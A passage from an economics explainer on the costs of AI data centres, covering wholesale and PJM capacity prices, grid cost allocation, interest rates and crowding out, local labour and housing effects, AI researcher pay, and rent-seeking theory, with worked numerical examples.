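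Suppose a region has four 100-megawatt plants and its customers use 250 megawatts. The nuclear and coal plants run at full output, a newer gas plant runs at half, and an older gas plant stands idle. The newer gas plant costs $40 per megawatt-hour to run, so that is the price. Then a new data centre uses another 100 megawatts. The operator has to start the older gas plant, and the price rises to that plant's running cost of $60.

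| | Running cost per megawatt-hour | Hourly income above running costs, before | Hourly income above running costs, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | $10 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Coal | $30 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Newer gas | $40 | 0 | $2,000 |
| Older gas | $60 | not running | 0 |

The older gas plant now corresponds to Ricardo's third grade of land, and its running cost determines the rent that better plants earn. Most of this income is a quasi-rent, because companies can build more plants over several years.

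Existing customers' bill rises from $10,000 to $15,000 an hour, and the data centre pays $6,000. Of the $11,000 increase in total payments, $5,000 covers the cost of generating more electricity and $6,000 is rent. Existing customers pay $5,000 of that rent and the data centre pays $1,000. If existing customers use as much electricity as before, their loss is purely a transfer to the owners of the three cheaper plants.

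A smaller data centre might not have affected anyone. The newer gas plant had 50 megawatts to spare, so a data centre that used only 40 megawatts would have left the price at $40.

### Wholesale prices so far

In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) rank real power plants in the same way. They estimate the running costs of almost 3,400 units that burn coal, gas or oil. For every hour from 2021 to September 2025, they find the cheapest way to meet demand in each region, then remove the data centres' share of demand and repeat the calculation. They try several assumptions about this share because companies do not publish how much electricity their data centres use.

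Data centres raised wholesale electricity prices by an average of 2 to 6 percent nationwide. In the region covering Virginia and the Carolinas, the increase was about $5 per megawatt-hour, or more than 10 percent. Texas has the second-largest concentration of data centres, but the increase there was less than $1, probably because developers have added so much new supply.

In one of the middle scenarios, data centres raised total payments to these plants by $34.4 billion over the whole period. Higher production costs account for $21.8 billion and rent for $12.6 billion. Kay and colleagues describe the rent as a transfer from consumers to suppliers, but data centres are also consumers and pay part of it, as in the four-plant example. About $7 billion of the rent arose in regions where regulated utilities charge customers the average cost of power, so customers there should eventually get it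 back. The remaining $5.6 billion arose in competitive markets, where owners can keep it.

Cheaper electricity does not seem to determine where companies build data centres. In 2024 and 2025 they put 12 percent of their computing in Texas and 39 percent in Virginia and the Carolinas. Minimising generating costs alone would have put about 49 percent in Texas and less than 1 percent in Virginia and the Carolinas. Moving the work would have saved roughly $50–100 million a month, which is little compared with what companies spend on data centres. Being farther from users or waiting longer for a grid connection could easily cost them more.

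In a moderate scenario, wholesale electricity prices could be 20 percent higher by 2028 than they would be without data centres. They could be 50 percent higher if developers finish every announced project on time and run it at full power around the clock, but Kay and colleagues consider this highly improbable. In that scenario, their model would not have enough power plants to meet demand in many hours.

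The forecast takes the supply of new power plants as given. If a quarter of those plants are being added only because of data centres, the price effect in late 2028 is about 10 percent smaller. Slower construction of wind and solar farms would make the effect larger. The model also holds power flows between regions fixed, so it may overstate price rises in places that could import more.

### Paying plants to be available

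In the four-plant example, the older gas plant sells electricity for exactly what it costs to run, which leaves nothing for insurance or major repairs. If its owner closed it, the region would run short whenever demand reached 350 megawatts. Some grid operators therefore pay plants for being available as well as for the electricity they produce.

PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. It forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve and buys capacity at auction, normally three years ahead. Utilities then pass the cost on to their customers. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives these results:

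| Year of delivery, from June | Price per megawatt-day | Price times quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

At these prices, a plant that PJM credits with 1,000 megawatts earns about $11 million from capacity in the first year and $119 million in the last. Rising demand does not explain all of the first jump, because in the same year PJM also changed how it rates plants' reliability and brought the territory of Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, back into the auction.

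The higher prices have brought in little new supply so far. The July 2026 auction attracted 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades, 0.4 percent of what PJM bought, and left the region 6,831 megawatts short of its target. PJM held that auction 23 months before delivery, which is too late to start building most kinds of plant. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, adds that investors hesitate because they do not know how fast data centres will grow or how PJM will change its rules.

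Most of the extra capacity income is therefore a quasi-rent on existing plants. Market power could also explain the price, since PJM's auction fails a standard test of whether the market could meet demand without three of its suppliers. But PJM limits the prices that owners of existing plants can ask for that reason, and owners withheld only about 280 megawatts that they were required to offer, so scarcity explains the price better.

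The price would have been higher still without a cap that PJM agreed with the states' governors and federal regulators. Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard* puts the uncapped price at $554.72 and the total at about $29.7 billion, some $13 billion more than with the cap. Most of the extra money would have gone to existing plants, so in the short run the cap mainly saves customers money at the plant owners' expense. But PJM rejects offers above the cap, and about 1,280 megawatts went unsold in an auction that was already short of capacity. PJM acknowledges that a cap can also discourage investment.

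Joseph Bowring, who heads the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of PJM's latest capacity auction to data centres, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over four auctions, the figure is $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion. That is more than five times the rent that Kay and colleagues found in competitive electricity markets across the country, partly because the auctions include data centres that are not yet built. Spread evenly, the $6.3 billion comes to $94 a year for each person in the region, although businesses, including data centres, pay some of it directly.

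Boswall, Knuhtsen and Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put more of the blame on PJM. They reconstructed the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both explanations could be right, because when supply is almost fixed, a small cut in demand lowers the price a great deal, whether from fewer data centres or a smaller reserve. The two estimates probably include some of the same costs.

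A data centre in PJM's forecast raises the price of capacity even if it never opens, whereas a company can bid up the price of memory only by offering to pay for it. Inside Climate News' *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power* describes a forecast that included seven Maryland projects, none of which had a formal agreement with a utility. Their developers could withdraw without paying anything. If they did, other customers' extra payments to existing plants would still be a transfer, but any new plant that PJM had paid for to serve those projects could be a waste of real resources.

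For this reason, consumer advocates in five states have asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to postpone PJM's next auction, scheduled for 9 December 2026. Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) reports that PJM wants to go ahead and points out that the price cap still applies.

### When a new customer lowers everyone's bill

A household's electric bill pays for power lines, substations and meters as well as electricity. The cost of this equipment hardly changes when customers use more power, as long as the grid has spare capacity. A new customer can therefore lower everyone else's share of that cost.

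Suppose a household pays $100 a month, $60 for fixed costs and $40 for electricity at the wholesale price. A data centre then increases total electricity use by 10 percent without adding to fixed costs, so the household's share of those costs falls to $54.55. If the supply elasticity is 1, the wholesale price rises by 10 percent and the household's bill falls to $98.55. If the elasticity is 0.5, the price rises by 20 percent and the bill rises to $102.55.

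Kay and colleagues derive the smallest share of the bill that fixed costs can make up if the bill is to fall:

minimum share = (1 + d) ÷ (1 + d + s)

Here d is the fractional increase in electricity use and s is the supply elasticity. In the example, the minimum is 52 percent with an elasticity of 1 and 69 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. Kay and colleagues estimate at least 56 percent for the median US region and more than 80 percent for many regions. Even this assumes the data centre needs no new lines and pays the same rates as everyone else. In the first case above, an increase of less than 3 percent in fixed costs would cancel the household's saving.

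An Electric Power Research Institute study reported by Rogelberg found that bills did fall in this way. Each doubling of data-centre capacity between 2015 and 2024 reduced average retail prices by 3.5 percent. Retail prices can fall even when wholesale prices rise, if the saving on fixed costs is larger. The average may overstate the benefit to households. Large users often pay less per unit, so their growth can lower the average even if nobody's rate falls.

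The effect is likely to be weaker now in places where the grid has little spare capacity. It could also reverse if demand falls short of forecasts. Asa Watten, one of the study's co-authors, warns that if utilities build for data centres that are never built, fewer customers than planned will have to share the cost.

### Transfers and real costs in 2035

Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang (2026), in *The Energy Cost of AI and Data Centers*, look further ahead. They combine the plans for 420 US data-centre projects, about 113 gigawatts in all, with regional supply curves based on individual power plants. If nobody builds new plants, data centres pay about $85 billion a year for electricity in 2035. HEC Paris gives the other yearly effects:

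| Effect | Amount | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Higher profits for electricity generators | $60 billion | Mainly a transfer |
| Higher profits for fuel suppliers | $20 billion | Mainly a transfer |
| Lost output outside the data-centre sector | $20 billion | Real cost |
| Damage from emissions | $80 billion | Real cost |

Adding the four rows would be a mistake, because the first two are gains to someone. The lost output is a real cost, but it may overstate the harm, since workers and materials a factory no longer uses can often produce something else. The table also omits the value of the computing, so it cannot show whether the projects are worth building.

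Emissions are a technological externality. The $80 billion estimate values the damage from carbon dioxide at $200 a tonne, which implies emissions of about 400 million tonnes a year. At $51 a tonne, which Kay and colleagues use as a moderate figure, the damage would be about $20 billion, the same as the lost output. Part of this damage falls on people in other countries, who have no say in American electricity policy.

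Lost output is only about 0.07 percent of US GDP, partly because many fossil-fuel plants have spare capacity and partly because electricity makes up just 2 percent of production costs. The national average price therefore rises only modestly, which seems at odds with the increases that Kay and colleagues forecast for 2028. One reason for the difference is that Darmouni and colleagues use annual totals. A plant that is half idle over a year may still run at full output on a hot afternoon, and an hourly model captures the high prices on such days.

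Building enough new power plants to bring the lost output close to zero would cost $300 billion for gas plants and up to $800 billion for wind and solar farms with storage. The expected cost of an efficient gas plant is 65 percent higher than in projections made before 2022, partly because of a shortage of gas turbines, which also delays construction. When a data-centre company buys a turbine for its own plant, a utility elsewhere may have to wait longer for one. Transformers are in similarly short supply. Until turbine and transformer makers expand their factories, a regional shortage of electricity therefore raises equipment prices for distant buyers, and the makers earn a quasi-rent.

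### Blackouts

Spare power plants also protect the grid in extreme weather. PJM wants enough of them to limit shortages to one event in ten years, which requires a reserve of 20 percent above peak demand. For 2028/29 it has 14.7 percent. PJM (2026) says this means "slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk" but does not necessarily lead to blackouts.

This shortage does harm outside the price system, as the queue did in the earlier example of a capped price. Everyone faces a slightly higher chance of losing power, unless the operator can choose which customers to disconnect. Darmouni and colleagues regard lower reliability and greater exposure to volatile fuel prices as the two main economic costs of AI's electricity demand, but their annual model cannot estimate the cost of lower reliability.

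### Power lines for a single customer

Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a line and a substation that only one data centre needs. The regulator spreads the cost over all customers according to how much electricity they use. The data centre uses 20 percent of the electricity, so it pays $20 million and everyone else pays $80 million.

This differs from a rise in the wholesale price in two ways. First, most of the $80 million pays for copper, steel and labour that could have had other uses, so no owner of a scarce input gains a matching amount. Second, the company building the data centre doesn't pay the full cost of its choice of site. If the site that needs the line is worth $30 million more to the company than one that already has a line, it will choose the site that needs the line, because its own share of the cost is only $20 million. That choice wastes $70 million, and the company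 would not make it if it had to pay the full cost.

The standard argument for leaving price effects alone depends on newcomers paying for what they take. Data centres do not do so here because of the regulator's formula for allocating costs, so a better formula can fix the problem. In practice, it can be hard to tell who needs a new power line. If the line also replaces an old one or serves a new suburb, charging the data centre its full cost would make the data centre pay too much.

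### Special rates and minimum payments

Virginia and Ohio now require very large electricity users to make minimum payments. Suppose a utility builds a 300-megawatt connection for a data centre, which costs $10 million a year, and the data centre uses only 150 megawatts. If the utility charges by use, at a rate that would recover the full cost at 300 megawatts, it collects $5 million and other customers have to cover the rest. A rule that the data centre must pay for at least 80 percent of the capacity it requested would raise its payment to $8 million. Such a rule also makes speculative requests for grid connections more expensive.

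Equipment can last for decades, so a short contract protects other customers only temporarily. If the data centre closes after five years of a ten-year contract and does not owe an exit fee, other customers may have to cover the equipment's cost from then on. A longer contract or a deposit reduces that risk but makes the data centre more expensive to finance.

Even if data centres paid for every new line, they would still push up wholesale and capacity prices. Kay and colleagues conclude that further payments may be needed to keep other customers' rates from rising. When the increase only transfers money, it raises a question of fairness more than efficiency, unless customers cannot borrow to cover a temporary rise in their bills, as in Lee and Schmalz's model.

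### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge and separate auctions

On 4 March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House to protect consumers from electricity price rises caused by their data centres. In July the White House extended this voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge to governors, utilities and developers. It said the pledge now covered 80 percent of the electricity delivered to US homes and businesses.

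Bowring thinks companies cannot keep the promise under PJM's current rules, because a single auction sets the capacity price for everyone. Even if a data centre pays for all the capacity it uses, its demand raises what households pay for theirs. He proposes that data centres contract for their own generation, and that PJM hold separate auctions, with 15-year contracts, for those that cannot.

In the four-plant example, such a contract could pay for another 100-megawatt gas plant with a running cost of $40. The price would stay high until the new plant opened, then return to $40, saving existing customers $5,000 an hour. The owners of the older plants would lose the rent they had gained from the data centre's arrival. The contract would also put the risk of a bad forecast on the companies that know most about their own plans.

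PJM is attempting something similar with a one-time "backstop" purchase, originally planned at about 6,800 megawatts. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC approved only part of the plan at the end of September 2026 because of concerns about who would pay. *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026) says bidding under the revised plan will open on 1 March 2027. PJM may need much less capacity by then, because utilities have lowered their forecasts of demand from large users. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) quotes analysts who think the purchase could shrink to 630 megawatts. If PJM had bought the original amount in September, customers might have paid for more than ten times the capacity they needed.

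### Data centres that can switch off

The grid is short of power for only a few hours at a time, so a data centre that stops drawing power in those hours needs much less new capacity. Canary Media describes a proposal from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, to let data centres connect as fast as they like, provided PJM can interrupt their supply until they bring their own capacity. In May the US Energy Department allowed PJM to cut off data centres and other large users during a heat wave, according to Energy Central.

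A permanent rule has been harder to establish. In October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail large users that lack matching new generation, because it thought the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The technology-policy think tank ITIF also opposes restricting one type of customer and would rather make it easier for everyone to connect (*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, 2026).

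Utilities could avoid singling anyone out by offering every large customer a cheaper or faster connection in return for accepting interruptions. A company that trains AI models might accept because it can pause training and resume later, while a hospital would pay for an uninterrupted supply. But faster connections alone would not supply power on the hottest days.

### Self-supplied power and federal legislation

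A data centre with its own power plant can stay off the public grid altogether. In the model of Darmouni and colleagues, this protects other sectors about as well as building the same plant on the grid. However, if the plant burns gas, most of the damage from emissions remains. Kay and colleagues note that on-site generators are often dirtier than those on the grid. The data centre's owner still competes for turbines and contributes nothing to the fixed costs of existing lines. If the data centre relies on the grid as a backup, other customers subsidise it unless it pays for the capacity that PJM keeps ready.

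On 21 July 2026 the Energy and Commerce Committee of the US House of Representatives voted 52–0 to advance a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity. The bill would require state utility commissions to consider ways of making data centres cover their own costs, but would let the commissions decide whether to adopt them. It would still have to pass both chambers of Congress to become law. State commissions set retail rates, so they could correct the charges for local lines and substations, but they could not redesign PJM's capacity auction, which FERC regulates.

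## Credit, skilled labour and land

Credit moves between borrowers more easily than electricity moves between regions. A pension fund that buys Amazon's bonds could have lent the same money to a government, a hospital or a home buyer. If AI companies' borrowing raises interest rates, borrowers with no connection to data centres also pay more. Economists call the resulting fall in other spending crowding out.

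Whether building a data centre displaces other investment depends on how much of the economy is idle. When many builders and factories lack work, the project employs some of them. Their incomes rise, and they save part of the increase, which helps to finance the project. Other firms may also invest more because they have more customers. When almost everyone has a job, total income cannot grow much, so interest rates rise until some other borrower gives up a project.

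The limit comes from the ways a country can pay for its investment:

private investment = private saving − government deficit + net lending from abroad

Suppose private saving is 20 percent of GDP, the government deficit is 6 percent and foreigners lend 4 percent, which leaves 18 percent for investment. If investment in data centres rises from 1 to 3 percent of GDP while saving, the deficit and foreign lending stay the same, other investment has to fall from 17 to 15 percent. This is true even if companies pay cash for servers, because their retained profits are part of private saving and their shareholders could have lent that money to someone else.

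### Krugman's comparison with the 1990s

In *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman argues that crowding out is already happening. Since the start of 2023, US business investment in information processing and software has risen as a share of GDP, while all other investment has fallen. He also reproduces a chart by the financier Steve Rattner that shows data centre construction growing as construction of houses, offices and factories declines. With unemployment fairly low and inflation high, the economy has little slack.

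Krugman considers the AI boom the main cause of the rise in long-term interest rates. The usual benchmark is the yield on ten-year US government bonds, which influences mortgage rates. Ma's *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt* (2026) reports that this yield rose by more than a percentage point in 2026 and at one point reached its highest level in 24 years. On 12 November it was above 5 percent. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Yield Rises Above 5% as Oil Prices Advance* (2026) reports that sales of existing homes in October were the lowest for more than 16 years.

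Technology booms do not always have this effect. In the 1990s, other investment rose along with technology investment. Krugman attributes most of the difference to foreigners, who lent and invested heavily in the United States then but have not increased their lending in the same way now.

The government's budget probably mattered as well. It moved from a large deficit in the early 1990s to a surplus in 1998, which left more private saving for companies and home buyers. By contrast, the deficit in the 2026 financial year was $1.99 trillion. Even in the 1990s, borrowers faced higher rates. The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech Driven Boom* (2026) reports that the dot-com boom raised the neutral interest rate (the rate, after inflation, that neither stimulates the economy nor slows it) and warns that the present boom may do the same.

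### Other explanations for high interest rates

Yields began rising after the Iran war started in late February 2026. Oil prices rose, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates to control inflation. By June, Lotfi Karoui of the bond investor PIMCO had concluded that these expectations explained the increase far better than AI did, according to GlobeSt's *Rising Treasury Yields Reflect Policy Shifts More Than AI Buildout* (2026). The deficit is another possible cause. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warned in April that larger deficits and growing public debt could push up long-term rates.

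AI companies borrow enough to affect the bond market. *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, by De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, starts from forecasts of about $300 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. Many of these bonds last for decades, so their prices fall sharply when interest rates rise, and investors want extra return for taking that risk. De Vere and colleagues calculate that the bonds would add about an eighth as much of this risk to the market as US government borrowing does. By June, Ramaswamy put the figure at 15 percent, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026).

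Two economists at AMRO, a research organisation for East and Southeast Asian governments, looked for the effect in daily prices, using 14 bond issues by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle between January 2023 and October 2026. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that the ten-year US Treasury yield rose by 0.038 percentage points more on announcement days than on other days. Even if all 14 increases had been permanent, they would add up to about half a percentage point over almost four years. The true effect could be larger, because investors often expect big deals before companies announce them, or smaller, because research at the Bank for International Settlements suggests that the effect soon fades.

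In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), Robin Brooks of the Brookings Institution uses a fall in AI share prices in early November 2026 to test whether AI borrowing had been holding up bond yields. If it had, yields should have dropped when investors began to doubt that companies could build so many data centres. Brooks finds that yields hardly moved and blames the deficit instead.

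One week is weak evidence, though. It included an election and a jobs report showing more than twice the growth forecasters expected, which would normally raise yields and could have hidden a fall due to AI. In October, yields fell as AI shares dropped. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) attributes that to investors rushing into safe government bonds, which would happen in many stock-market scares regardless of how much AI companies were borrowing.

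AI investment has therefore probably raised long-term rates somewhat, as Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh also believes, but the evidence does not show that it is the main cause of their rise. Krugman's charts also cannot show what other investment would have been without the boom. They begin three years before yields jumped in 2026, so the jump cannot explain any decline in those years. Developers may be avoiding offices, for example, because many people now work from home.

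Krugman also notes in an earlier article, *Warning*, that economists have struggled to find any effect of interest rates on business investment. If the effect is weak, higher rates can explain falling home construction better than falling investment in factories. Competition for electricians, transformers and memory may crowd out more industrial investment than higher rates do.

### Who gains from higher rates

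Higher rates are a pecuniary externality. Home buyers pay more to borrow, and savers who buy new bonds earn more. People who already own bonds lose, unlike landowners in Ricardo's theory, who gain when rents rise. If yields rise from 4 to 5 percent, a ten-year bond paying 4 percent loses about 8 percent of its value. Savers can respond by lending more, and foreign money can arrive within months, but so far neither has been enough to keep rates down.

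The transfer itself wastes no resources, but the tax system may direct credit to the wrong projects. Krugman argues that tax law, especially the One Big Beautiful Bill of 2025, in effect subsidises data centres. The law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. On its own, this deduction only cancels the tax on a new investment's return, but a company that also borrows to buy the equipment and deducts the interest receives a subsidy. The rules also favour servers over offices, whose owners deduct the cost over 39 years. It is less clear that the system favours servers over houses, because homeowners have their own tax breaks.

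### Why chips are less sensitive to interest rates than houses

A server loses value so quickly that interest is a small part of its yearly cost. To recover the price P of an asset over n years at an interest rate r, its owner needs equal yearly payments of

P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

The table applies this to $100 of spending on each asset. The lifetimes of the data-centre assets are within the ranges companies use in their accounts.

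| | Years | Yearly cost at 5% | Yearly cost at 6% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 6 | $19.70 | $20.34 | 3.2% |
| Data-centre building | 15 | $9.63 | $10.30 | 6.9% |
| House with a 30-year mortgage | 30 | $6.51 | $7.26 | 11.7% |

The same rise in rates increases the home buyer's payments almost four times as much, in percentage terms, as the server owner's. A company expecting large profits from AI will therefore rarely cancel a data centre, which is mostly equipment, over a percentage point of interest. The house is more likely to go unbuilt, even if AI did little to raise rates.

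### Two studies of jobs and house prices near data centres

Data centres also compete for local workers and land, but simply comparing places with and without them would be misleading because companies choose places that are already growing. To avoid this problem, Alvarez, Argente, Chow and Van Patten use a shift-share method on US counties between 1995 and 2020 in *Data centers and local economies in the age of AI*. They predict each county's data-centre growth by multiplying a feature the county had before the boom, such as its distance from long-distance fibre cables, by the industry's growth in other countries. They then test whether counties with higher predicted growth did better.

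In the May 2026 version, a county with about 2.7 times the total data-centre revenue had 3.9 percent more jobs in 2020. Its house price index (1995 = 100) was 17.7 points higher, or about 8 percent of the average 2020 level.

The effect on electricity prices is harder to interpret because the unit of the estimate, 0.009, is unclear. It is probably dollars per kilowatt-hour, which would make the effect 0.9 cents, or more than 8 percent of the 2020 price. The average change over 25 years in the same data is 0.038, which matches the rise in US electricity prices of nearly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in that time. If the figures were proportional changes, the effect would be 0.9 percent, but the average rise over 25 years would be only 3.8 percent, far less than the actual rise.

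Most of the house-price effect remains when counties are compared only with others in the same state. The effect on jobs is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, and the effect on electricity prices almost disappears. The original comparison may have picked up differences between states, or utilities may spread higher costs across a whole state, which a comparison within states would miss.

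More seriously, one of the two features used for prediction was a county's share of the country's urban college population in 1980, and university cities have prospered since then for many reasons besides data centres. By one measure in the study, having a data centre raised a county's total employment by about 19 percent, which is hard to believe when data centres employ so few people. A later version of the paper replaces the college-population feature with historical evidence on where fibre routes were cheap to build and where data centres could connect to them. It still finds gains in jobs and house prices, followed by a rise in electricity prices.

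*New evidence on data center employment effects* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) compares places that received their first large data centre with places where developers announced one and then cancelled it. The data run from 2003 to 2024 and cover about 1,500 facilities and 52 cancelled projects. In results revised in August 2026, data-processing employment rose by 56 percent over the first decade and telecommunications employment by 43 percent. Both industries are small in most counties, so these increases amount to roughly 100–200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, and home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent.

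The revision was large. In May, Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* had used data on about 770 facilities to compare each host county with a weighted average of similar counties that had no large data centre. It found 4 to 5 percent more private-sector jobs, about 4,400 in the median county, and wages about 3 percent higher, with no clear effect on house prices. The newer comparison better accounts for why companies choose a site, but it relies on only 52 cancelled projects, and some developers may have cancelled because the local economy was weakening.

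The two studies agree on pay more closely than they first appear to. Alvarez and colleagues find that a county's total wages rose by 5.9 percent, but the number of tax returns rose about as much, so wages per return hardly changed. This fits Bahar and Wright's revised result.

Their findings on jobs differ more, and other research does not resolve the difference. Athens Independent's *Why better-off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers* describes a study in which employment rose by 0.9 percent in the first three years and about 3.5 percent in the longer term. *Is AI Trained on Public Money?* (2025), which covers 2010 to 2023, finds no detectable effects on local electricity prices or businesses. None of these studies measures the effect of the much larger campuses that companies are building now.

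### Land and house prices

House-price studies can disagree because they compare different places. *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (Liu, 2026) compares homes within 1.5 miles of a data centre in Virginia or Texas with homes 5 to 10 miles away and finds no average difference in price. This comparison would not detect a price rise across the whole area, such as one caused by new jobs, because both groups of homes would gain. A county average can hide a fall in the value of the closest homes if noise makes them less attractive.

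If Bahar and Wright are right, the owner of a $300,000 house gains $6,000 to $15,000. A tenant paying $15,000 a year would pay $300 to $750 more if rents rose in proportion, with no increase in wages. Building more homes can limit these increases where planning rules allow. The study in the *Athens Independent* found a 16 percent rise in building permits, but new homes take a year or more to plan and build, and permits do not help if builders are busy on data centres.

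The scarce feature of a data-centre site is usually its access to power and fibre. If farmland sells for $10,000 an acre and an AI company offers $100,000 for an acre beside a large substation, the extra $90,000 is a rent on the location. Nobody can create more land there, but a utility can build another substation elsewhere. As more sites become usable over several years, the rent falls, unless the original site has another advantage, such as being close to users.

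### Electricians and construction costs

A study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that each megawatt of AI data-centre capacity takes about 1,800 hours of electricians' work. A 200-megawatt campus would need 360,000 hours, or 180 electricians for a year. At $100,000 each, their pay would total $18 million. Doubling it would add only 0.2 percent to the $8.2 billion cost of the campus, and the owner might willingly pay that to avoid leaving billions of dollars of chips idle. If electricians' pay is 3 percent of the cost of a house, doubling it raises the cost of the house by 3 percent, and some buyers will decide not to buy.

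Wages are already rising for some workers. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) cites reports that workers with specialised skills can double their pay by moving to data-centre projects. It also finds that building costs rose by more than 7 percent in a year in Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas, compared with 3.9 percent nationally. On a house that cost $400,000 to build, the difference is about $12,000. Data centres may not explain the whole difference, since other large projects and local material shortages also raise costs.

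Electricians from other regions can arrive within weeks, but they leave shortages behind and may need a new licence. Training new ones takes an apprenticeship of four to five years, according to CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, which estimates that 63,000 to 140,000 additional skilled workers will be needed by 2030. The lowest figure incorrectly assumes that investment peaked in 2025.

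High wages can slow training. Electricians with data-centre experience can earn $80,000–120,000 on building sites but often only $50,000–70,000 as instructors, so the boom draws instructors away just when more people want to train. Much of the increase in electricians' pay is therefore a quasi-rent that could last most of a decade. Paying instructors more would shorten that period, but electricians who already have licences would lose some of the extra pay.

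### The pay of leading AI researchers

In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs Meta's competitor OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior roles could pay that much. Even offers near that size are far more than most researchers could earn outside AI.

Ricardo's reasoning about good and bad land helps explain the high pay of top AI researchers. Suppose one researcher's ideas would make Meta's computing 1 percent more productive, and the next-best candidate's ideas would make it 0.9 percent more productive. If Meta spent its entire 2026 capital budget, about $140 billion, on computing, the difference between the two researchers would be worth $140 million. Companies with similar budgets would make the same calculation, and the better researcher could receive most of that sum as they bid against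 each other. If the companies spent a tenth as much on computing, the same difference in productivity would be worth only $14 million.

How much of a salary is economic rent depends on the alternative it is compared with. If a researcher could earn $400,000 outside AI, OpenAI offers $5 million and Meta offers $6 million, then $5.6 million of Meta's offer is rent relative to working outside AI. Meta still has to pay more than $5 million to outbid OpenAI. Moving to Meta adds to the world's research only if the researcher achieves more there than at OpenAI. Some of the pay may also reward years of study and the risk of choosing a field that might have failed. A company may also pay too much, because nobody can measure a researcher's contribution in advance.

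Universities can rarely match these offers, so they lose researchers, as other employers did during the 1980s defence build-up. If those researchers also taught, fewer students may learn the subject. A doctorate often takes five years or more, but physicists and mathematicians can move into AI much sooner, and companies can train people themselves. Experience with the largest models is scarcer, because few organisations can afford to build them. New entrants should reduce the pay of ordinary researchers first. The very best would keep a large premium as long as they remained better than the newcomers and companies kept spending heavily on computing.

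## Rent-seeking, or spending resources to capture a rent

Rent-seeking means spending resources to capture a rent without producing anything of matching value. The rent only moves from one party to another, but the time, labour and materials spent on capturing it are used up. By contrast, an electrician whose pay doubles because of data-centre building receives a rent without using up anything to get it, as does a memory maker that already owned its factories when prices rose.

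How much rent-seekers waste depends on how they compete. Suppose a government has one import licence to give out, worth $100 to each of four companies. If it auctions the licence, the companies bid the price up to $100 and taxpayers get the money, so almost nothing is wasted. If officials instead choose the company with the most persuasive case, all four hire lawyers and lobbyists who could have done other work.

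### Tullock's thieves and Krueger's import licences

Economists in the 1950s and 1960s found it hard to show that monopoly did much harm. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) reproduces two estimates of the loss in the United States, 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national output. The usual method counted as a loss only the sales that a monopolist's high price prevented, and treated the monopolist's profit as a transfer from customers.

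In 1967 Gordon Tullock argued in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (reprinted in 2008) that this left out an important cost. A firm gains by spending $99 to drive out its rivals if it can then earn a monopoly profit of $100. Its accounts will show a profit of $1, and the $99 will look like any other business expense. Tullock compared this to theft, in which the stolen money is only a transfer but the thief's time and the victim's locks are real costs.

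Anne Krueger named rent-seeking in her 1974 paper *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, which studied countries that limited imports by issuing licences. Some governments gave manufacturers licences in proportion to the size of their factories, so companies expanded factories that were already partly idle. Others divided licences among all the wholesalers that applied, which attracted too many small wholesalers. Where officials decided case by case, companies moved to the capital, paid bribes or hired officials' relatives. A bribe only transfers money, but the chance of receiving bribes can lead people to spend years qualifying for government jobs.

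In Krueger's model, people keep joining the competition for licences until it pays no better than ordinary work, at which point the wasted resources are worth as much as the rents. Krueger estimated rents in India at 7.3 percent of national income in 1964, mostly from import licences, and rents from import licences in Turkey at about 15 percent of national output in 1968. These rough figures measure the rents, and they equal the waste only if competition for licences was as open as the model assumes.

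With rent-seeking, a restriction on supply does more harm when buyers hardly reduce their purchases as the price rises, because these buyers pay the largest rents and companies have more to compete for. Economists usually expect the opposite when they leave out rent-seeking.

### How much rivals spend on a prize

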